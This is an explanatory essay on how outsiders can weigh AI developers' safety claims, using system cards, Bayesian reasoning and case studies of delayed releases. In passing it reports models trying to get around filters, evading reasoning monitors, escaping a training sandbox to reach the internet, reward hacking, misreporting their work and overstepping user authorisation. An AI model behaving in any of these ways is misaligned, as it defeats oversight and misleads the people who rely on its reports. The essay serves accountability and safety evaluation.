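# How outsiders can check an AI lab's safety claims

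## What a safety claim is and how evidence bears on it

A *safety claim* is an AI developer's statement that a given model is safe enough for a given use, or that the developer tested it in a given way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish accounts of their testing. Customers, insurers, legislators and journalists have to decide how far to believe these claims, and few of them can repeat the tests. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, according to *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Business Standard, November 2026).

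A safety claim can be accurate, mistaken or empty. It is empty when nobody looked hard for the danger, or when the people who looked could not change the release. Four kinds of evidence help an outsider judge which kind a claim is: releases the company delayed to its own disadvantage, findings it published in full, faults it fixed before launch, and testers who do not answer to the people building the model.

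### From training to release

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The developer first trains the model on a vast amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints* (Anthropic prefers "snapshots"). An early checkpoint may behave quite differently from the version that goes on sale.

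The developer can also run the same checkpoint with or without its *safeguards*, which are anything that limits harm from a model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. When Anthropic asked the finished Opus 5 to run a covert influence campaign, the model refused, which revealed little about its ability to run one. Anthropic therefore also tested the helpful-only version and found it well below the skill needed to run such a campaign on its own.

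*Internal deployment* means use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. It carries its own dangers because the model may be working on the company's real code and networks. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It pairs research with isolated computing environments, internal deployment with close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether the model does what its makers intend), and external deployment with protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

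OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that before staff could make general use of the model, the company's flagship of September 2026, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, set alignment tests that could block internal use, and initially restricted access. Internal use also yields evidence, as when Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered.

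Testing happens at all these stages. Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints during training, then judges the version it intends to release, taking into account the trend across earlier checkpoints. Some tests are automated sets of questions or tasks, and others need people. A *red team* is a group assigned to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the failures. The *capability team* is the staff responsible for making the model more capable and releasing it. A *remediation* is a change the developer makes to a model or its safeguards in response to a fault found in testing.

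A test shows only what the testers managed to draw out of the model. *Elicitation* is their effort to bring out the most it can do, for instance with better prompts, extra training, software tools or more computing time. A low score after weak elicitation therefore offers little reassurance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. In that test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at 100 million.

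Thorough testing also takes time. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that automated tests take a few days, tests that include manual work take about one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps human subjects take several weeks. A company that releases a model four days after finishing it can therefore have run only automated tests on the finished version.

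### The documents along the way

A *safety framework*, which usually exists before the model does, is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Its *risk thresholds* are the levels of dangerous capability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

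Under the same document, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the danger and recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Other companies' frameworks share many features with OpenAI's. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include conditions for halting development, an intention to elicit a model's full abilities, and a timetable for tests.

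A company may drop a promise when it revises its safety framework. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. To check whether a decision followed a company's policy, an outsider needs the version in force on the day of the decision.

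A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. The public tends to get the details late. Shortly before the Astra launch, for example, OpenAI described some of its preparations but left fuller results for the card, which would appear on release. Anthropic's system card covers one model and explains how that model changes the company's overall view of risk, while a separate Risk Report, published on its own schedule, covers all the company's models together. Someone who reads only the card may therefore see the conclusion but miss much of the argument for it.

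System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and had logged edits on three dates by the end of that month. It added limitations to the alignment chapter, corrected health scores from a test it had misconfigured, and attached appendices on more products. Anyone quoting a card should give the date they read it.

The remaining documents are reports by *outside evaluators*, organisations that test a developer's models or review its evidence but are not owned by the developer. METR, the UK institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, have all tested OpenAI models.

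Aviation and nuclear power use a stricter kind of document, the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. In its September 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), which implies that it does not have them yet.

### What different outsiders can see

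The *public reader* works from what a company chooses to publish and what anyone can learn by using the released product. Most journalists, academics and customers are in this position. Brundage and colleagues consider such material valuable but insufficient. They argue that it rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the result holds in other settings and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies also redact some of the documents they publish. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted copy of the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

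An *evaluator under contract* sees more but may be less free to discuss it. OpenAI says in its playbook that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning during a test, in evaluations since GPT-5. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator that works even more closely with the developer, placing staff inside it for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Such access requires a private agreement. Brundage and colleagues, who grade the assurance such work can give on a four-level scale, point out that the public rarely sees the terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

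The UK's AI Security Institute belongs in this group even though it is part of a government, because its pre-release tests depend on working with the companies. In *Early lessons*, the institute judges that the science is not yet mature enough for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

Unlike readers and contractors, a *regulator or court* can, within the limits of the law, demand documents and answers and punish false ones. But it often arrives after the event, and it asks about what the law covers, which may not be what worries everyone else. Companies write separate documents with these authorities in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to its duties under a California law and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI warns there that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Two conclusions about the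 same model can therefore differ without either being false, so anyone comparing a legal filing with a system card needs to compare their definitions first.

### Turning a vague assertion into a claim

"Rigorously tested" is hard to believe or disbelieve, since hardly any discovery would show it to be false. It becomes a claim that someone can check when it answers five questions:

1. Which version of the model did the developer test?
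2. Which danger was it looking for?
3. Which risk threshold did it apply?
4. What evidence did it gather?
5. What decision followed?

Readers can easily overlook which version of a model was tested. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it put the model through its "full suite of predeployment safety evaluations". It generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each answer, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. This may be sensible, but a customer who uses Pro should find out which of the results came from Pro.

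A score alone is not enough evidence for a safety claim. OpenAI's own playbook recommends that a report on an outside test state the claim at issue, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation method and the checks for errors. In one of its examples, METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, meaning the length of task the model can complete at a stated level of reliability, measured in human working time. The raw result was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from "reward hacking", in which a model earns points through a shortcut without doing the work. The estimate fell to about 6 hours, so a reader who saw only the raw result would have thought the time horizon was more than twice as long.

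The decision is the easiest of the five parts to leave out, but it deserves the most attention, because a test is a formality if no result could have changed the decision.

A sentence about Claude Opus 5 shows how the rewriting works. Anthropic writes: "We have determined that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." Material from elsewhere in the same card fills it out:

> Anthropic assessed the release candidate of Claude Opus 5, using evidence from earlier checkpoints as well (*version*), for its ability to help create new chemical or biological weapons (*danger*). The threshold was whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need (*risk threshold*). In automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and slightly better on some, but the company had other evidence that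 Mythos 5 is stronger in this field (*evidence*). Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is below the threshold and released it with the same class of protections as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 (*decision*).

The longer version is deliberately easier to challenge. The automated tests do not show the difference between the two models that Anthropic needs, so the comparison depends on the "further evidence", which a critic can examine next. The comparison also helps only if Mythos 5 is below the threshold, which a critic can check in the Mythos 5 card. Finally, Anthropic says that it may omit costly work, such as trials with human subjects, for models that do not push the frontier, so a critic could ask whether it ran such a trial for Opus 5.

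In the Astra card, OpenAI says that its new model resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse) much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this claim partly on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The claim doesn't describe the tests, but the chapter on jailbreaks gives several of the missing details. OpenAI attacked Astra without the extra filters that protect it in normal use, and checked whether it would help with biological, violent and cyber harm. It used a fixed set of hostile prompts, half of them from an automated attacker not used to produce the training data, as well as attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation.

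OpenAI compares Astra with earlier models but states no risk threshold, so a reader can't tell what score would have delayed the launch. A model can improve on its predecessor and still be too easy to break. OpenAI's claim could be true, but it is a claim about progress, which is weaker than a claim about safety.

### Why some signals count and others do not

Evidence supports a safety claim only to the extent that it is difficult to produce without a real safety process, in which testers look hard for danger and can stop a launch. A developer that has only a good communications department can still publish a framework, call its testing rigorous, and issue a long system card with charts. Since a developer with a real process can do the same, an outsider learns little from these things about which kind of developer it is.

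A safety signal is hard to fake when a company that only pretends to care about safety would find it much harder to send than a serious company would, either because it lacks the knowledge or because it would lose something it is not prepared to lose. Expense alone is not enough, since a lavish safety conference costs both companies the same. A specific technical finding takes knowledge, because somebody has to have run the test, and an invented finding may fall apart when outsiders try to reproduce it. A late launch loses sales and gives rivals time. Delaying a launch and naming the specific finding behind the delay is therefore hard to fake for both reasons.

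Unflattering detail can work in the same way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of the risks of two new models. The company reported that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and that it had adjusted the models' refusals in response. It also reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. A company that had tested nothing would struggle to write this and would have little wish to. Such admissions still deserve some caution, because a company can disclose a modest fault to win trust for a larger claim.

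### How far to move a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns this reasoning into arithmetic:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are how strongly someone believes a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should believe it afterwards. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the company's statements are based on a real process. Even if that is true, the model may be unsafe, because an honest and diligent process can miss a danger.

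Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a company has a real process, then sees it delay a launch, at real cost, over a finding that it names. Suppose also that a company with a real process would do this in 30% of its launches, since even careful testers often find nothing serious enough to justify a delay, and that a company without one would do it in 5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6. The reader's odds therefore rise from 1:1 to 6:1, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

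The table sets this beside two weaker pieces of evidence. All the probabilities are illustrative and come from no data set.

| Evidence | Probability if the process is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly delay with a named finding | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| A system card exists | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| One release without a delay | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

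The existence of a system card is hardly evidence at all, because nearly every developer would publish one in either case. Its contents may be much stronger evidence. A launch on schedule is mild evidence against the company, since most launches go ahead on time whoever is in charge. The probabilities of an on-time launch, 0.70 and 0.95, are 1 minus the probabilities of a costly delay, 0.30 and 0.05, so anyone who would think better of a company for a costly delay has to think a little worse of it when none occurs.

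A reader's conclusion also depends on their starting estimate. A sceptic who gives the company a 20% chance of having a real process has prior odds of 1 to 4. The same delay raises the sceptic's estimate to 60%, and a sympathiser's from 80% to 96%. They still disagree, but the delay has multiplied the odds by six for both.

The 0.05 is the weakest number in the calculation. Companies postpone products for many reasons, including unfinished features and a shortage of computing power, and a hollow company might claim that an ordinary delay was for safety. If that happened in 15% of its launches, the likelihood ratio would drop from 6 to 2 and the belief from 86% to 67%. It is therefore worth an outsider's time to ask what else could have produced the evidence.

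The ratios for several signals can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the process is real, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing another. Signals from a single source seldom meet this condition. Suppose a company announces a costly delay over a named finding, and its system card later describes a fix for the same fault. Taken alone, the description of the fix might have a ratio of 4 (say 0.40 against 0.10). If these signals were independent, multiplying the delay's ratio of 6 by 4 would give 24, and a belief of 96% that the process is real.

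But a company that has already announced a fault will almost certainly describe a fix, whether or not the fix is substantial. Given the announcement, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.75, for a ratio of 1.2. The combined ratio is then 7.2 and the belief 88%, barely above what the delay alone justified. Five news articles that all rely on one company blog post add even less. A second signal has nearly its full weight when it reaches the outsider by another route, such as a report that an outside evaluator was free to publish or a document released under a court order.

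## Delayed and cancelled releases

A delayed release supports a company's safety claim if the company gave something up by delaying and did so for the reason it states. News coverage often doesn't establish either point. Reporters have described a postponed training run as a postponed product, and have called the same model both "paused" and "scrapped" in one article. An outsider therefore has to establish what happened before deciding what a delay means.

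### Six questions about a delay

Outsiders can first check whether the company held back training, internal deployment, a public release or a single feature, such as web browsing. A company that postpones a public release may still be using the model internally. A company that postpones training loses no immediate sales, but it delays every product that depends on the new model.

The next step is to find a release date set beforehand, since a delay can only be measured against one. A date the company had already published is best. If the company reveals the original date only when it announces the delay, outsiders have to take its word that the date was firm.

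The third question is which finding, if any, the company names. If it says "In tests, the model hid what it had done," outsiders can look for that behavior in the next version. They have nothing specific to look for if the company says only "We want more time for safety."

Outsiders can then estimate what the company gave up by delaying, based on what it could have expected at the time. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed its release for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, and the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. That is a large sum, but the reason for the delay was a broad worry about unleashing the technology and starting a race, not a test result that anyone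 could later check.

A delay also needs a stated condition for ending it. The company could visibly fail to meet a condition like "until the filter stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks", whereas "until we are satisfied" lets it release the model whenever it likes.

A regulator, or an outside evaluator with access to internal schedules, could confirm the company's account of the pause. A later system card could also help confirm it by including results from before and after the pause.

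A delay in February 2025 does fairly well on these questions. Anthropic was about to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned Amodei that people might use it to make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report, describes competitors rushing out models and an open funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it. The danger was specific, and Anthropic used the test results to decide when to end the delay. But the delay was brief, and much of the story depends on what people at Anthropic told a reporter.

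### Other reasons for being late

When a lab delays a release for reasons other than safety, the most common one is that the product isn't finished. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but Amodei later promised it only "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked the delay to a wider difficulty in getting large improvements from new models. If Anthropic had called this a safety delay, few outsiders could have contradicted it. Outsiders can usefully check whether the model eventually released differs mainly in its safeguards or in its abilities.

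A lab may also hold back a release because computing power is scarce. When Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release in 2026, much of the discussion concerned the danger. A comment in *AI 162 visions of mythos* noted that Anthropic had also called the model very expensive to serve and wanted to make it more efficient first. Both reasons can be true, but if the model was too expensive to sell widely, Anthropic gave up less by withholding it.

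Publicity and share sales are harder to test for because they concern motive. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for the industry to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days earlier. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some people saw this as marketing ahead of the listing, but chose to take Amodei at his word.

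A company's statements alone are weak evidence, whatever its motive. When it actually delays a release, outsiders can ask whether it did the work it said it needed the time for, without first judging its motive. A company that delays only for show has little reason to move engineers, rebuild a filter or publish a failed test.

Some delays are not the developer's choice. In June 2026 the US government kept Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak. In *AI #173*, thezvi counted seven days of the outage and argued that the fix the government wanted was impossible. A forced stop like this is evidence about the regulator, but it shows almost nothing about whether Anthropic would have stopped on its own.

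### OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI promised to release an *open-weight* model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. OpenAI then postponed the release twice, for different reasons.

In June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the release of the company's open-weight model to later in the summer, saying his researchers had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time. That delay was for an unfinished product and shouldn't count as a safety signal. On July 11, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without setting a new date. He wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that nobody can take weights back once they are out.

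The July postponement is better evidence. It came days before a planned launch, and the stated reason makes sense for a downloadable model, because a company can patch or withdraw a model it hosts but not copies that others have downloaded. However, Altman mentioned only tests still to be done and named no finding. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to delay, which was to avoid an unfavorable comparison with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the day of the postponement.

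How OpenAI used the delay helps to distinguish between these explanations. It released the model on August 5, under the name gpt-oss, with a paper on the worst harm an attacker might do with it. OpenAI's researchers had trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and they reported that even this version stayed below the "High" threshold of the company's safety framework. Outside experts had reviewed the method. The tests that Altman said he needed therefore exist, and other researchers can attempt them on the published weights. The tests may have been under way before July, so they don't prove that safety alone caused the three-week wait, but if OpenAI had invented the reason, it would have had much less testing to report.

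### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September 2026 training pause

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and other outlets described the decision in different terms. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote "shelved". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also used "scrapped", and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reported much the same, citing The New York Times. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* used "pauses" in its headline but "scrapped" in its text. All the reports support the narrower claim that OpenAI withdrew the October release and gave no new date.

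OpenAI gave unusually specific reasons. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them accurately what work it had done. Rai reported that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not disclose its actions correctly, and that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. NDTV Profit reported that the model also tried to use external tools when that could be unsafe. Jain added that the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks, and described a trade-off between persistence and restraint.

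The decision also had a real downside for OpenAI, which had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The news came on the eve of its annual developer conference, when a company that didn't mean its safety claims would have preferred to announce a launch.

This evidence is weaker for two reasons. A company that cared only about its customers might also have held the model back, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The tests were also OpenAI's own. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software it relies on) in simulation. That finding makes it plausible that GPT-6.1, a closely related model, would also overstep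 its instructions, but it doesn't confirm what OpenAI found.

By November OpenAI was describing the risks of GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model is GPT-6.1 with more training, then GPT-6.1 was in practice delayed by a month or two rather than cancelled. Either way, readers can look up the two faults Jain named in the later model's system card.

OpenAI had made a separate decision a few days earlier to stop some of its other work. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company reported the incident on September 25 and halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1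 Astra.

This pause is tied to a more specific finding than any other case here, since OpenAI gave a date, a mechanism and response times. It also covered much more than one product. But it followed a containment failure, as had other pauses in August around GPT-6 Astra. Stopping after an escape shows that a company can detect one and has people with the authority to act. It is weaker evidence that the company looks hard for danger beforehand, and only OpenAI could judge whether its condition of "further precautions" had been met. The pause is also another possible reason for GPT-6.1's fate, because a company that has suspended tool use in its best models would struggle to finish and launch a new one built around tools.

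### Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Most of the essay proposes federal legislation, but Amodei lists the delays among the steps he says Anthropic has already taken. He also says the company has given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission.

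Some of the coverage merged separate decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was delaying a model's public release and that this gave its researchers six more weeks. The passage Johnson quotes from the essay gives no length for the release pause. The six weeks apply to *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Scripps News and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both distinguished the release pause from the pretraining delay. Limited use by Anthropic's own staff is a third decision.

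| | Pretraining of the next model | General release of new models | Internal use of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | Start moved from November to January | Some launches pushed back | Full deployment delayed, with limited use meanwhile |
| **Stated reason** | A higher standard of security and alignment | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls |
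| **Incident or fault named** | No incident, says Amodei | Yes, in general terms | No specific fault |
| **Length** | At least six weeks | Until the classifiers improve | Not stated |
| **Who decides when it ends** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The release pause has the clearest finding. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's *misuse classifiers*, filters that try to catch dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The admission is mildly embarrassing, which is some reason to believe it. But in his passage on the delays, he does not identify the launches that were delayed or the test that the classifiers failed. Scripps News noted that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its Mythos and Fable lines. Those launches may have come before the pause or met the standard, so they do not contradict Amodei,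 but they do mean that an outsider cannot identify the pause from a gap in the release calendar.

The pretraining delay, by contrast, has a definite length but no finding behind it. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay's main aims were to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment. A good process should act before anything goes wrong, so the lack of an incident doesn't count against Anthropic. But it leaves outsiders with no fault whose repair they could later verify.

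Amodei called the loss "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. ABC News reported an independent estimate that supports this. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks in late 2026 are worth roughly twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. Smaller-scale research during the delay will win back part of that time, according to a note to the essay reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

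Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, a gain of nearly $200 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. A single day's share price has many causes, so the rise does not show that the delay was harmless. But anyone who argues that caution hurt Anthropic will have to look for evidence that it lost ground to rivals, since its shares did not fall that day.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the most detail on how Anthropic is using the extra time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The transfers are the most persuasive detail because they take people away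 from making models more capable. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei himself described the number as typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry.

The rival explanations can now be tried against these facts:

- **An unfinished product.** If the restricted clusters were not ready in November, Anthropic may have had no good place to train the model anyway. The delay would still serve security, but it would reveal less about what the company is willing to sacrifice. An evaluator could settle this by finding out whether Anthropic had older clusters free on which it could have started on time.
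- **Scarce computing power.** Pretraining occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips. If Anthropic spent the six weeks renting that capacity to paying customers, the delay partly paid for itself.
- **Publicity.** Amodei openly wants to influence other companies by showing that responsible practices are possible, so publicity is part of the stated purpose. That gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice, but it would also look foolish if staff or evaluators revealed that nothing had changed.
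- **A share sale.** Anthropic had already raised about $81 billion when the essay appeared, so the delay could not have helped to sell those shares. A listed company still cares about its share price, and it would help to know when Anthropic made the decision. If it did so before November 19, a reader should check what it told investors about its training schedule.

Outside evaluators could confirm that a training run was delayed. METR, SecureBio and Accenture have all placed evaluators inside Anthropic. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed this but judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was providing the full "employee-like access" they had promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Even limited access should let evaluators see a training schedule. A public statement from METR that Anthropic had planned a run for November, could have started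 it and did not would be stronger evidence than any further detail from Amodei.

Until then, the odds should move only moderately. Suppose a company with a real process would postpone a major training run in this way 15% of the time, and a company without one 6% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which takes a reader from 50% to 71%. For the release pause, whose fault is described only loosely, 30% and 10% would be reasonable guesses. That ratio is 3, which would take the same reader from 50% to 75%. Multiplying the two ratios would give 88%, but both statements come from one essay by one man with one purpose. A combined ratio of about 4, or 80%, seems closer to what the two statements justify. These figures are illustrative, like those in the earlier table.

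More evidence will come in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If training begins on schedule and Anthropic doesn't explain what improved, there will be less reason to think the delay reflects a real process. A published before-and-after measurement would strengthen the case, as would an extension that the company clearly did not want. Anthropic also plans to try a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it to improve future ones. On-site evaluators could check this by comparing the dates.

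### What the companies have promised in writing

Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require any of this, though it once might have. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes the replacement as softer language about responsible development, with promises to put safeguards in place and publish roadmaps and risk reports.

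Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Many people in the industry share the premise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and accepted in it that no single lab was in a position to slow down alone.

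The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify dropping the pledge. Nine months later Anthropic postponed a training run on its own, with competitors still close behind, so a unilateral pause of some length was evidently possible. The old pledge was open-ended, which a company could fairly treat differently from a six-week delay, but Anthropic could have kept a limited pledge. In his November essay, Amodei asked for laws that would impose something close to the dropped pledge on everyone, by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

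OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* pledges to hold back models at the "High" threshold, but it allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

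The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the exception. The others depend on OpenAI's judgement when it would be under pressure to match a rival. The exception also makes the promise depend on what the least careful company in the field does.

Changes like these affect what outsiders can infer from a later delay. When a clear pledge requires a company to delay, doing so keeps its word, and going ahead would publicly break it. Without a pledge, a delay is voluntary. It may reveal more about the current leadership's priorities, but it gives no assurance about the next model. Anthropic's November delays were voluntary in this sense.

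### Reports of shortened testing

There is also evidence that companies have released models when testers wanted more time. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

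In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does save time, but the AI Security Institute estimates that expert red-teaming takes weeks, so efficiency cannot fully answer the complaint about shorter testing. One person who helped test GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

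Later evidence is mixed. Within a week of the Financial Times story, METR disclosed that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around the model, which supported the newspaper's account. By late 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra over its own test results, so at least one set of tests did stop a launch. thezvi assumes that the major developers now test before release, using third parties, and worries instead that the results may have no consequences. The 2024 and 2025 reports do not establish how OpenAI treats its testers now, but they are a reasonable starting point for judging a launch on a tight schedule, and they show why every system card should state how many days testers had with the final version.

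### When nothing is delayed

A company that has never announced a delay may have an ineffective safety process or a very good one. If it tests checkpoints throughout training, it can find a fault months before launch and fix it without moving the date. It may also build spare time into its schedule. Engineers in other industries would see repeated last-minute postponements as a sign of poor planning, and an AI company shouldn't get credit for finding problems late.

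Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several on-time releases by the same company lowers a reader's belief too much, because the releases are not independent. Whatever allowed the company to launch the first model on time, whether early testing or indifference, probably allowed it to launch the others on time too. In the earlier table, one release without a delay had a likelihood ratio of 0.74. Multiplying the ratios for five such releases would give about 0.22 and cut a reader's belief from 50% to 18%.

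Delays can also go unnoticed by outsiders. Few people outside Anthropic could have noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent an extra week in testing, and a company that never announces release dates can postpone a launch by a month without outsiders knowing. GPT-4o came out on time after a week of hurried tests, and from outside its launch looked much like one that had followed months of careful work.

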